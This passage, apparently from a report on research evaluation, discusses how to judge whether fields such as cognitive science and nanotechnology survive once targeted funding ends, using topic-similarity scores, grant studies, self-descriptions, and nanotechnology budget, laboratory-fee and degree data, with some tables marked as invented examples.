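The lack of a common curriculum is therefore good evidence that cognitive science did not become a unified discipline, but weak evidence that it failed to survive. Universities still offer the degree, researchers still submit papers and the society still meets, all without Sloan's programme. With a shared core, employers would know what a graduate had learned, and a lecturer trained at one university could more easily teach the subject at another. But a field can recruit successors without one if students can find supervisors, learn methods that others in the field recognise and get jobs afterwards,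 so an evaluator should check those things directly.

By the definitions used here, cognitive science is only partly absorbed. Much of its research is now done in psychology departments, but the name, the journals and the society have outlasted the funding, and computational modelling still distinguishes the field. The small number of doctoral departments is a more serious weakness than the varied curricula, because it leaves the field dependent on other disciplines to train and employ most of its researchers.

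### When a centre's grant ends

Research centres are meant to be the most direct product of targeted funding, and many receive money for a fixed term. The survival of a centre's name is a poor measure of what the centre leaves behind. In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, another American foundation. Miller calls the centre a success, citing its young researchers who went on to become important psychologists. A count of surviving centres would not include people who had moved elsewhere.

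The conferences on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, ran from 1945 to 1953. Abrahamsen and Bechtel write in *History and core themes* that cybernetics did not last as a unified movement but influenced many other fields. In particular, researchers pursued artificial neural networks until the 1960s and took them up again in the 1980s. An evaluator would have recorded a failure after looking for cybernetics conferences in 1960, and might have done so after looking for work on neural networks in 1975.

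One of Sloan's smaller grants in cognitive science may have had the largest effect. According to Miller, it allowed Michael Gazzaniga, at Cornell's medical school, to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. The James S. McDonnell Foundation then took over funding the field. A former president of the foundation recalls, in a piece published by the Association for Psychological Science, asking Miller for help with a programme in cognitive neuroscience after 1986. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that McDonnell and the Pew foundation put up $12 million, including $1.2 million for each of six institutions.

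Miller was involved in both programmes, so he is not a neutral judge of how much the Sloan grant mattered. If he is right, though, the usual indicators would not capture the grant's effect. Núñez and colleagues observe that cognitive neuroscientists generally choose to publish outside cognitive science journals, so their work would not count towards the survival of the field that Sloan named. The case also does not show that research could continue without a large funder, since McDonnell and Pew supplied new targeted money within about a decade.

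Teaching programmes can also pass from one funder to another. In 1996 Atlantic Philanthropies awarded $1,475,000 over 109 months for a new undergraduate minor in cognitive science in the workplace. The grant ran until about 2005, so the minor's existence in 2004 would not have shown whether the university was willing to pay for it.

The share of centres that survive depends heavily on the test used for survival. The following numbers are invented and describe 20 centres five years after their grants ended.

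| Test | Centres that pass |
|---|---|
| The centre still has a name and a website | 16 (80%) |
| It still employs research staff | 12 (60%) |
| Its research groups still work together | 9 (45%) |
| They do so without money from the original funder | 5 (25%) |

A funder could truthfully report that 80% of its centres had survived, although only a quarter meet the definition of self-sustaining. The evaluator should apply the same tests to comparison centres that never received the grant, because centres also close for reasons other than the end of a grant, such as the retirement of a director.

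The evaluator should also find out who pays for the five. A university that has moved the centre's staff onto its own budget has made a long commitment, whereas a three-year government grant leaves open whether the centre will last. Companies may pay for longer, but they can steer the centre towards problems they want solved, and the original research may stop even as the centre prospers. For the four centres that still work together on the original funder's money, the evaluator should separate grants won in an open call from further targeted funding. A centre that wins open competitions has shown that its work can compete with other topics, though it still depends on that funder continuing to make grants.

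## What researchers work on, and what they call themselves, after the grant

An evaluator can follow a centre's researchers, because the centre may keep its name after they have moved on to other problems, or close while they continue the work elsewhere. Their papers show whether they still work on the field's questions, and their CVs and web pages show whether they still use its name.

### Turning papers into topic shares

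The analyst first assigns each paper to a topic, often using the same citation clusters that define a field's boundaries. The analyst then calculates the share of a researcher's papers on each topic in each period. The table gives an invented example, with five-year periods, of a researcher who wins a grant on a topic the funder chose.

| Period | Papers | Old topic | Neighbouring topic | Funder's topic |
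|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 10 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| During the grant | 10 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After the grant | 20 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Topic similarity is a score for how close two of these lists are. The usual choice is cosine similarity. If *p* and *q* are the shares in two periods, then

similarity = (*p*~1~*q*~1~ + *p*~2~*q*~2~ + *p*~3~*q*~3~) ÷ [√(*p*~1~² + *p*~2~² + *p*~3~²) × √(*q*~1~² + *q*~2~² + *q*~3~²)]

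The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two periods have no topic in common. For the periods before and during the grant, the numerator is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.20. The two square roots in the denominator are 0.76 and 0.66, so the similarity is 0.40. The similarity is 0.95 between the periods before and after the grant, and 0.64 between the periods during and after it.

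This researcher had never published on the funder's topic before the grant and now publishes four papers on it every five years, even though a score of 0.95 looks like a complete return to the old work. Researchers who continue at this rate could be enough to keep a field going.

Cosine similarity is also unaffected by how much someone publishes. In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) distinguishes specialisation, the share of someone's work that is on a topic, from experience, the amount of work they have done on it. Papers on other subjects reduce specialisation but not experience. In the example, the funder's topic falls from 60% to 20% of the researcher's papers, but the number of papers on it falls only from six to four.

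A low similarity score can also mislead. Suppose a researcher's later papers were 10% on the old topic, 80% on the neighbouring one and 10% on the funder's. The similarity between the periods before and after the grant would be only 0.50, so an evaluator might conclude that the grant had a lasting effect, although the researcher has largely left the funder's topic. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of papers on the field's topic.

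The result also depends on how narrow the topics are, because with narrow topics even a small change of subject counts as a move. The formula gives a move to a closely related topic the same weight as a move to a remote one. Alnor's measure avoids this by giving partial credit for related subjects.

### Grantees in Britain, Norway and Switzerland

*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared British researchers whose funder proposed the aims of their grants with others who proposed their own. An earlier version of the study is in Madsen's doctoral thesis, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021). The study covers 10,475 grants in physics, engineering and bioscience, of which 900 were targeted. Every grantee had at least two papers in each period, and Madsen and Nielsen sorted the papers into 868 topics. These are the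 average similarities.

| Periods compared | Targeted grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before and after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| During and after | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Researchers with targeted grants changed topic more during the grant than researchers with other grants, and afterwards both groups moved back towards their earlier interests. Madsen and Nielsen matched the two groups on characteristics such as discipline, career length, earlier publications and size of grant, which left 5,184 grants. In the matched data, targeted grantees scored 0.084 lower than the others during the grant but only 0.021 lower after it. All the scores fell when the analysis used 3,972 narrower topics, but the pattern stayed the same.

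Some of this apparent return comes from how they defined the periods. Their "during" papers are those reported as results of the grant, and their "after" papers are later work unconnected with it. Because a grant's results concentrate on its topic, a researcher who worked on the old topic throughout, with the grant as a side project, would seem to leave and come back. These definitions exaggerate the movement in both groups, so they don't explain the gap between the groups.

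The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) avoided the problem by following researchers' whole output before, during and after their grants from the national research funders of Norway and Switzerland. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026) reports that topics changed gradually under both targeted and other grants, with no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes. But papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, which fits the British finding that the difference was greatest in the grant's own papers.

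*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* (Brady, Traag and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, explains the method. For each topic, the team compared how likely a researcher was to publish on it before and after the grant. They then compared the changes with those under non-targeted grants, because researchers also change topics without encouragement from funders. Their first results, which also drew on a Danish foundation, suggested that researchers' publications closely matched the targeted funding. The two findings are compatible if funders mostly gave the money to people who already worked on the topic.

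A small group of grantees can also change permanently without much effect on the average. Madsen and Nielsen looked at the quarter of grantees whose work changed most from before the grant to after it. This group included 27.7% of the targeted grantees and 24.8% of the others, a gap of 2.9 percentage points, or about 26 of the 900 targeted grantees. The gap comes from the unmatched data, and some of the 26 may have moved to topics that no funder chose. Still, 26 people could be enough to start a small field.

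### Applicants who moved without winning

Mancuso and Broström's *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (a 2023 working paper, published in *Research Policy* in 2026) compared researchers' papers with the text of the funder's call for proposals. This can show whether researchers moved towards the funder's subject, which a similarity score based on their own past work can't. The study covered 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018 on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. The calls drew 1,234 applications, 152 of which were funded.

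They scored the similarity with latent semantic analysis, which represents each text by groups of words that tend to occur together. They matched applicants to researchers in Sweden who published in the same subjects but hadn't applied. The matching was based on career and publication record, and on how close their work had been to the call in each of the previous five years. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how far each group's work moved in the five years after the call.

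| Groups compared | Extra movement towards the call, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Applicants moved by only 0.12 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve. But rejected applicants moved almost as far as applicants overall, and their movement levelled off after about three years without reversing.

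Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application gives researchers ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they lose, and that many find other money for the work. People may also have applied because they were already planning to move. Matching on past papers can't rule this out, because those papers don't show what researchers planned to do next. In the published version, Mancuso and Broström accept that they haven't definitively separated the effect of the scheme from the effect of who applied. With only 152 winning applications, they could also have missed a modest effect of winning.

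The scores also depend on wording, so an applicant who starts describing the same research in the call's vocabulary will seem to have moved towards the call's topic. Citation clusters are less prone to this error, since relabelled work will probably still cite much of the same literature.

The Swedish result also complicates the choice of a comparison group. If a call changes the work of winners and rejected applicants alike, comparing the two groups will show no effect even though the call had one. An evaluator should therefore also compare both groups with similar researchers who never applied.

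Rejected applicants can themselves help show whether the field survived. If many of them still work on the topic five years later, somebody else is paying for it, and the evaluator can identify that source from the acknowledgements in their papers. Their continued work would be better evidence of other support than anything the grantees did during their grants.

### The cost of changing topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to make researchers change topic. He studied NIH requests for applications, which reserve money for research on a stated subject. NIH staff told him that they often used these calls to fill gaps in the research they funded. Myers scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, and estimated how similarity and money affected whether scientists applied.

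Similarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year.

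One standard deviation is not a large change. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a vaccine against the Zika virus in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against an HIV-like virus in monkeys would be about one standard deviation further away. Part of the difficulty of switching is equipment, since a single item for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. The rest comes from what scientists know and what they like to study.

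A researcher who has bought the equipment, learned the methods and trained a team for a new topic has a reason to stay with it when the grant ends. So many British grantees drifted back to their old topics that most had probably never moved completely, although Madsen and Nielsen did not test this.

According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners moved their research towards the call more than losers did, unlike in the Swedish study. The difference faded within about five years. They suggest that the results may differ because Myers studied biomedicine and measured similarity with its standard subject headings, a method that does not work for most of the Swedish calls.

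### Newcomers and larger programmes

The drift back to old topics may be less discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a field with grants than it seems, because it describes established researchers, who had an old topic to return to. Madsen and Nielsen required two papers from before the grant, and Mancuso and Broström followed only the lead applicants. A doctoral student whose first paper came from the grant would be in neither dataset.

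Suppose a programme funds 100 established researchers, who train 200 doctoral students. When it ends, 85 of the 100 go back to their earlier topics. Half the students leave research, and 40 of the remaining 100 continue on the programme's topic. The field now has 55 researchers, 40 of whom trained in it. A study of only the original grantees would correctly find that the programme had almost no lasting effect on them, but it would miss the 40 former students who make up most of the field.

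Real students may not stay in such numbers. Madsen cites research showing that people are especially likely to change topic when they move from a doctorate to a postdoctoral post. But Alnor cites a study of sociologists in which those who kept publishing on topics close to their dissertation were more likely to become supervisors, and so to train students of their own. Tham and colleagues studied delays in NIH grants and found that newcomers are also more exposed to a loss of money. Newcomers, who have the weakest ties to another topic, may therefore be the first to leave research.

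To adapt the method for newcomers, an evaluator can start from the doctoral thesis and measure the share of former students who still publish on the field's topic five years later. The comparison group is students who trained on similar grants from open calls. Former students who have stopped publishing altogether should stay in the total, because they count as losses to the field too.

None of the four studies is a good test of a large, long programme. The Swedish calls had about seven winners each. A typical NIH request offered $2–3 million over four years, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) in its summary of an earlier version of Myers's study. The Sloan Foundation's much larger programme on microbes in buildings ran for 15 years, long enough to support someone from a first degree to a permanent post, and to pay for the meetings and centres that make a topic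 a safer career choice. According to ACSH, Myers thought that lasting change would probably need much larger and more sustained investment.

The Norwegian and Swiss data may include some programmes on that scale. But RoRI combined programmes with many different aims and designs, and warns that their effects may vary, so a large effect in a few of them could fail to show up in the overall result.

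The British comparison also provides little evidence about losing a funder, because everyone in it had a grant. It shows only how targeted funding differs from open funding. Even when a grant ends, the funder may continue to support the topic. To study what happens when a field's main funder leaves, the evaluator needs people whose grants ended when the whole programme did.

### How researchers describe themselves

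A researcher can stay on the same topic for a whole career and change what they call it several times. The name matters to a field's survival because researchers who share it can find one another, and because students and employers search for it. An evaluator can look in several places for the name a researcher uses, but in some of them someone else may have chosen the words.

| Source | Who chooses the wording | What to watch for |
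|---|---|---|
| Subject of doctoral thesis | Student and supervisor | Shows where a career began but never changes afterwards |
| Job title | Mainly the employer | Shows that an employer will use the name, but changes slowly |
| CV or short biography | The researcher | May suit the funder or employer who will read it |
| Keywords on an online profile | The researcher | Easy to collect, but often out of date |

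To measure how researchers describe themselves, the evaluator starts with a fixed list of people that includes grantees, their former students and a comparison group. Archived web pages and old CVs show how each person described their work at several dates. Two coders who don't know who received funding independently record whether the field's name appears, and whether it is the person's main description or one item in a long list. They record this second detail because the title "Professor of nanotechnology" shows a much stronger identification with the field than listing "nanotechnology" ninth among ten research interests.

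The evaluator should compare documents of the same kind. A biography from a grant application tends to use the funder's language, so comparing it with a later university web page could make a researcher seem to have stopped using a field name that they never used among colleagues.

People who leave research often lose their web pages. If 150 people used the field's name when the programme ended, five years later 100 of them might still have a page, with 70 still using the name. That is 70% of those with a page, but 47% of the original group. Both figures are useful because the first measures whether people kept the name, while the second also reflects the field's loss of people.

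In their study of the Sloan programme, Hicks and colleagues asked 80 researchers how they described their own work, but this approach was unsuccessful. Thirty replied, and their answers could not be predicted from their papers.

Thirty answers are too few to show that self-description is unrelated to publications, and the people who replied may not have been typical. If 20 of the 30 had described themselves as members of the new field, the true number among all 80 could have been anywhere from 20 to 70, because 50 didn't reply. The attempt does show that an evaluator shouldn't infer how people describe themselves from their papers without checking, since someone trained as an engineer may still call themselves an engineer after ten years of publishing on indoor bacteria.

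A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring every applicant to describe their field in a few words, and grantees to do so again in each annual report. It would then have answers from nearly everyone, including rejected applicants, before the programme ended.

### Who takes up a field's name

Nanotechnology shows how money can change who uses a field's name. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five groups from the early 1980s to 2005: futurists and government officials at the centre of the field, and scientists, entrepreneurs and companies serving the field at its edge.

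At first, the futurists and officials defined nanotechnology broadly and welcomed new members, because a larger field could attract more money and attention. As the money increased, the groups at the edge of the field began to claim membership, and some stretched the definition further. The futurists and officials came to see this as a threat to their identity and their access to resources, so they narrowed the definition.

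The number of people who called their work nanotechnology would have risen during the expansion even if nobody's research had changed. The number whom the central groups accepted as members could have fallen later, also without any change in the research. The evaluator should therefore record who is applying the name, because a scientist's decision to stop using it is different from an official's decision to stop accepting that the scientist's work qualifies.

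Money was not the only reason people joined nanotechnology. Grodal and Granqvist (2014) found in *Great Expectations* that, while the field's definition was unclear, people's emotional responses to how others talked about it played an important part in whether they joined. If excitement leads people to adopt a field's name, disappointment might lead them to drop it, even if funding is unchanged. So a fall in the name's use just after a budget cut does not prove that the cut caused it.

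Grodal's study ends in 2005, before US funding for nanotechnology peaked, so it is evidence about how groups adopt and defend a name while funding is growing, but it can't show how many dropped the name after the peak.

### When the topic and the name part ways

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four possible outcomes for each person. The invented numbers below show how many of 100 researchers had each outcome five years after the programme ended. At the end of the programme, all 100 worked on the field's questions and used its name.

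| | Still uses the field's name | No longer uses the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Still works on the field's questions** | 40: still in the field | 25: absorbed into another discipline, or avoiding the name |
| **Works on something else** | 15: in the field in name only | 20: has left |

A search for the field's name would find 55 people and a search for its topic would find 65, but only 40 people would appear in both. The similar totals could therefore make the two searches seem to agree more than they do. An evaluator with only one kind of evidence can't tell how many of the people found still both work on the topic and use the name.

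The 25 researchers who kept the topic but dropped the name may fall into two groups. Some may have been absorbed into an older discipline, publishing in its journals and training students who have never heard of the field. Others may still meet and collaborate as before but avoid a name that has become unfashionable or politically risky, just as some of the NIH project summaries no longer named the populations studied. Co-authorship and citations can help separate the two groups. If the researchers still mainly work with and cite one another, the field may have survived largely intact without its name.

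The 15 who kept the name but changed topic may have moved with the field to new questions. If many of them took up similar topics, and newcomers are working on those topics too, the field's subject has probably changed. If each took up a different topic, the name is no longer much of a guide to what they work on.

Researchers can also relabel their work at the start of a programme, and a table that begins when the programme ends will miss this. Madsen notes that funders who set priorities may simply be paying for existing research under new headings. To detect this, the evaluator compares each person's topics before and during the programme. If someone adopted the field's name but the similarity between the two sets of topics is close to 1, they probably relabelled their work.

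The table works only if the evaluator measures topic and name separately. If the topic test relies on words in titles and abstracts, and the field's name is one of those words, a researcher who drops the name will also seem to have left the topic. Removing the name and its variants from the text before scoring reduces this problem, as does using citation clusters. When a researcher's result changes with the method, the surest check is to have a specialist read a few of their papers with the name blacked out.

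## Nanotechnology after its funding peak

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. In the United States, much of the targeted money for it comes through the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which began in 2001 and now involves 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions. NNI funding has never stopped, but it fell after 2010, partly recovered, and now faces a large proposed cut. The case is therefore evidence of how a field responds when its main funder spends less or relabels its spending, but not of what would happen if that funder withdrew.

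### Less money, from different agencies

The NNI has no budget of its own. Its total is the sum of what each agency counts as nanotechnology spending.

| Financial year | Billions of dollars at the time | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 2010 | 1.91 | 2.75 |
| 2018 (estimate) | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| 2024 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| 2026 (request) | 1.45 | 1.37 |

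The right-hand column adjusts for US consumer prices and assumes 3% inflation a year after 2024. Adjusted spending in 2024 was 18% below the peak, although unadjusted spending was higher than in 2010. The 2026 request, also adjusted, is half the peak. The 2018 estimate dates from before that year's spending was final, so the dip may have been shallower than it looks.

The figures from 2024 onwards come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The last figure is only the president's request, and Congress sets the final amount. The 2019 request was also low, at $1.4 billion, but spending had reached $2.25 billion by 2024.

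The proposed cut would also change who pays for the research.

| Agency | 2024, $ million | 2026 request, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 764.9 | 459.0 | −40% |
| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 368.0 | −22% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 453.0 | 131.1 | −71% |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | 374.2 | 394.2 | +5% |
| NASA | 80.1 | 27.1 | −66% |
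| All others | 106.2 | 69.7 | −34% |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 1,449.1 | −36% |

The military's share of the total would rise from 17% to 27%, while the share from NSF, which funds basic research and education in every discipline, would fall from 20% to 9%. Across all agencies, spending on education and training would drop 66%, from $26.6 million to $9.1 million. A field with cuts like these would probably lose students before it lost established researchers.

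Some changes in the NNI total reflect only changes in what agencies count. NASA now includes a division that it used to leave out. The National Science and Technology Council omits a biomedical agency's supplementary spending from its chart of past funding. That spending was $2.9 billion in 2020, more than the NNI total for 2024. Agencies also gave small businesses $230.5 million in 2023 for work that the government classes as nanotechnology, where the listed topics include peptides for controlling invasive ants. Some of the agencies' calls for proposals did not mention nanotechnology.

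### Laboratories that outlast their grants

Wang and colleagues note that funding had ended for most of the multidisciplinary nanotechnology centres at universities by 2018. Shared laboratories kept their funding for longer. They hold equipment that few research groups could afford alone, such as electron microscopes and cleanrooms for making tiny devices, and outsiders can pay to use them. NSF has supported such laboratories for nearly 50 years, since before the NNI existed.

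The laboratories belonged to one national network from 2004 to 2015 and then to another, the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI). According to the network's annual report, NNCI (2026), NSF spent about $165 million on the second network over ten years, and the network's 16 sites offered more than 2,200 tools. The programme ended in August 2025. Thirteen sites carried on under extensions that gave them more time but no new money, and the other three had already lost their grants.

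A joint programme, the National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure, is due to replace the old network. In its announcement, NSF offers up to $100 million over five years for as many as 16 sites. NJIT's *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)*, a university's summary of the call, gives a range of $60–100 million and a proposal deadline of 14 May 2026. That range would be $12–20 million a year, compared with an average of $16.5 million for the old network, so the two are about the same size before inflation.

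The criteria for choosing sites have changed more than the amount of money. Under the NSF call, a laboratory has to show that it can meet users' needs in quantum information science as well as in nanotechnology. A laboratory that serves mainly chemists and biologists could therefore lose its place even if demand for it has not fallen.

Laboratories had already begun to adapt. CU Boulder (2025) credits its shared nanofabrication laboratory with helping to win $20 million from NSF for a "National Quantum Nanofab Facility". This may be more than relabelling, because many quantum devices have nanoscale parts. Among papers that acknowledged the old network's grants, the share containing the word "quantum" rose only from 31% in 2018 to 36% in 2025, so a lot of this work predates the new programme. However, this measure is imprecise because it includes papers on quantum dots, long a standard topic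 in nanotechnology.

The new name could distort the budget figures too. The 2026 request includes only $4.2 million for nanotechnology facilities and instruments at NSF, far less than the joint programme would cost in a year. If NSF counts most of the programme as quantum research, official spending on nanotechnology will fall even though the same kind of laboratory receives the money.

The network has already lost some of its staff and activities because of the gap between the two programmes. It held no annual conference in 2025. At the Virginia Tech site, the laboratory now pays one specialist's whole salary from its own budget, the assistant director has moved to another programme and the outreach coordinator has left the university. Someone who judged the site by its equipment would miss most of the loss, because the microscopes are still running and the site bought a new one during the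 grant's last year.

### Income from user fees

User fees are the best evidence that the laboratories might manage without a dedicated grant.

| | 2015–16 | 2018–19 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,909 | 13,355 | 15,263 |
| Users from companies | 1,413 | 1,961 | 2,128 |
| Users from other universities and colleges | 1,060 | 1,531 | 1,442 |
| New users trained | 4,116 | 5,194 | 5,163 |
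| Fees from the sites' own researchers | $20.6m | $23.2m | $33.0m |
| Fees from outside users | $13.5m | $20.5m | $23.6m |

Total fees reached $56.6 million in the last year, more than three times the average annual grant from NSF. Fees were 66% higher than in the first year, or roughly a quarter higher after inflation. Some sites added or dropped laboratories in 2020, so the years are not perfectly comparable.

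Some of this fee income probably comes indirectly from the government. More than half of the fees came from researchers at the sites' own universities, who probably paid largely out of research grants. NNCI estimates that the laboratories support nearly 4,000 grants a year and that NSF awards 20–25% of them, more than any other outside funder. A cut at NSF could therefore reduce both the laboratories' direct support and their users' ability to pay fees. Fees from companies depend less on the government, and just over half of the outside users come from companies.

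The number of new users fell by 9% in the final year, from 5,676 to 5,163, while the total number of users rose by 4%. A fall in newcomers is an early sign of decline, but one year does not establish a trend. NNCI suggests that cancelled federal grants may have kept some outside users away in 2025.

The network also counts the connections between its sites and other universities whose researchers use them. It counted 296 in the first year, 395 in the fourth and 378 in the tenth. The count restarts each year, so it can fall when researchers stop coming. It tracks laboratory use and doesn't show whether researchers worked together.

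### More papers, in more disciplines

Wang and colleagues tested whether publications had declined along with US funding. The worldwide count from their nine-part search more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, and growth slowed only slightly, from 8.8% a year in the first five years to 7.6% in the next five. Assuming research takes two or three years to be published, the second period mostly reflects work done after US funding peaked in 2010, so the counts show no sign of a worldwide decline.

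The increase was very uneven across disciplines.

| Where the papers appeared | 2007 | 2017 | Growth | Share in 2007 | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 35,055 | 94,688 | 170% | 36% | 44% |
| Materials science | 33,471 | 80,345 | 140% | 34% | 37% |
| Physics | 38,335 | 59,875 | 56% | 39% | 28% |
| Engineering | 24,922 | 41,342 | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Biological subjects | 7,386 | 17,012 | 130% | 8% | 8% |
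| Nanotechnology journals | 28,346 | 45,906 | 62% | 29% | 21% |
| Other subjects | 9,012 | 30,490 | 238% | 9% | 14% |
| All papers | 98,427 | 216,459 | 120% | | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a journal can belong to several subject categories. Most of the additional work appeared in journals outside the nanotechnology category, especially in chemistry and materials science. Wang and colleagues found nanotechnology papers in 249 of the database's 252 categories.

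The newest topics show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used software to find terms that were new, persistent and growing quickly between 2013 and 2017, and grouped them into 22 emerging topics. Most concern energy or two-dimensional materials, such as sodium-ion batteries and black phosphorus. Only two, a type of generator and a cellulose fibre, have "nano" in their names. The method favours new terms over established ones, so it is less likely to select terms with a prefix that researchers have used for decades. Even so, a student entering one of these areas might never need to call the work nanotechnology.

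Widening coverage in the database may have inflated the growth. Wang and colleagues doubt that it explains much of the shift between disciplines.

### Whether research abroad hides the American cuts

A worldwide count of papers is a poor way to detect the effects of cuts in one country. Suppose American researchers contributed to a quarter of the papers in 2007. If their output had then stayed flat for ten years while output elsewhere grew as it actually did, the world total would still have risen by about 105%, instead of the actual 120%. An analyst who saw only the total would probably conclude that the field was thriving.

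American output grew by 59% between 2007 and 2017, or about 4.7% a year, slightly faster than the long-run growth of science as a whole. The world total grew by 120%, so the American share fell by a little over a quarter. By 2017 China published the most papers, followed by the United States and India. Some of the fastest growth was in countries that had published very little before. Saudi Arabia went from 58 papers to 3,496, and Malaysia from 176 to 3,020.

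Wang and colleagues suggest that the decline in US funding may explain the slower American growth. That is plausible, but the comparison with China is weak evidence for it, because China was gaining on the United States in most of science, including subjects where American funding had not fallen. It would be better to compare American nanotechnology with other American research in chemistry and materials science. If nanotechnology grew more slowly than those subjects only after 2010, the cuts would be a more likely cause.

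Internationally co-authored papers make the American figure harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report papers "associated with US authors", which seems to mean that a paper by an American and a Chinese researcher counts in full for both countries. Foreign funding can therefore keep the American count high. If 100 papers have an American author and 20 of them are shared equally with one other country, splitting each shared paper in half gives an American contribution of 90 papers. If 40 are shared, the contribution falls to 80, but the count is still 100.

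An evaluator could separate these effects by counting only papers whose authors all work in the United States and that acknowledge no foreign funder. This count would understate the field's health, since working with well-funded colleagues abroad is a legitimate way for American researchers to survive a cut, but it would show more clearly how much research American money still supports.

Foreign funding also limits what can be concluded from the worldwide growth. China maintained or increased its support during these years, so nanotechnology as a whole has not had to go without targeted funding. The growth is good evidence that the field no longer depends on the United States alone, but it does not show that the field could do without any government programmes.

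### Degrees with and without the name

The shared laboratories roughly indicate where nanotechnology researchers now train. Thirteen of the 16 sites reported the degrees their universities awarded to people who had used the laboratories in 2024–25.

| Department | Doctorates | All degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science and engineering | 176 | 377 |
| Chemistry and biochemistry | 129 | 202 |
| Chemical engineering | 80 | 184 |
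| Electrical and computer engineering | 76 | 288 |
| Mechanical engineering | 71 | 174 |
| Physics | 58 | 110 |
| Nanoengineering | 21 | 61 |
| Nanoscience | 8 | 36 |
| All other departments | 153 | 544 |
| Total | 772 | 1,976 |

Departments with "nano" in their names awarded only 5% of the degrees and 4% of the doctorates. The national share could well be lower, because the network includes a joint school of nanoscience and nanoengineering, which most universities do not have. Sites sometimes had to assign a degree to the closest matching department, but this is unlikely to change these shares much.

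Most of these students will get degrees in chemistry, materials science or engineering, whatever they studied in the laboratory. That makes the research fairly secure, since universities will keep those departments open with or without the NNI. It also makes degree statistics a poor way to detect whether nanotechnology has disappeared, because a materials science department could stop working on nanoparticles, take up something else and award as many degrees as before.

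The laboratories also supported nearly 140 courses, with 4,022 students, in departments ranging from physics to art history. This breadth suggests that the equipment is useful, but it is weaker evidence that nanotechnology is a field with its own students, because many of these students will have needed only a microscope.

### Social research on nanotechnology

A much smaller field developed alongside the laboratory research to study the ethics, politics and public reception of nanotechnology. In the United States it depended heavily on two NSF-funded centres, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose core grants ended around 2016. Companies had little reason to pay for this work, so the end of those grants tested the field's survival more directly than anything the laboratories had yet faced.

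Scholars in the field responded by widening its subject. Its journal, *NanoEthics*, now has the subtitle "Studies of New and Emerging Technologies". Its society began as the Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies and later replaced "Nanoscience" with "New". A broader name lets the same scholars study whichever technology is attracting attention and money.

One of its training programmes has survived by repeatedly finding new sponsors. Arizona State's Center for Nanotechnology in Society paid for the first four sessions of an annual winter school for graduate students, and the network of shared laboratories paid for the next eight. In 2025 more than 80 people applied and the organisers invited 12. When the network's money ran out, the Sloan Foundation paid for the session in January 2026. The foundation's support covers one year, and NNCI says the organisers are looking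 for other funders.

The number of applicants to the Winter School on Emerging Technologies is a good sign for recruitment, but not necessarily for research on nanotechnology. Since the pandemic, the school has concentrated on helping young researchers in any discipline increase the impact of their work on the world. Its survival is therefore better evidence that a group of teachers has stayed together than that they still study the original questions.

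Other training relied on the laboratories' grants. At the University of Texas at Austin, Lee Ann Kahlor, a communication researcher, led work on the social side of nanotechnology for a decade, and the programme funded and trained a new doctoral student each year. The Texas site is one of the three that lost their grants. The outlook for new federal money is also poor. The 2026 request would cut the NNI's spending on "responsible development" by 71%, from $53.9 million in 2024 to $15.5 million, and that category also covers research on health and environmental safety.

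Social research on nanotechnology has therefore kept some of its people and institutions for about ten years, but it has not become self-sustaining. Until 2025, much of its training still depended on money from NSF's nanotechnology budget that came through the laboratories.

### Absorption or survival

Laboratory research in nanotechnology has clearly survived, in the sense that more people are doing it than before the funding peak. It is harder to say whether nanotechnology has survived as a field of its own.

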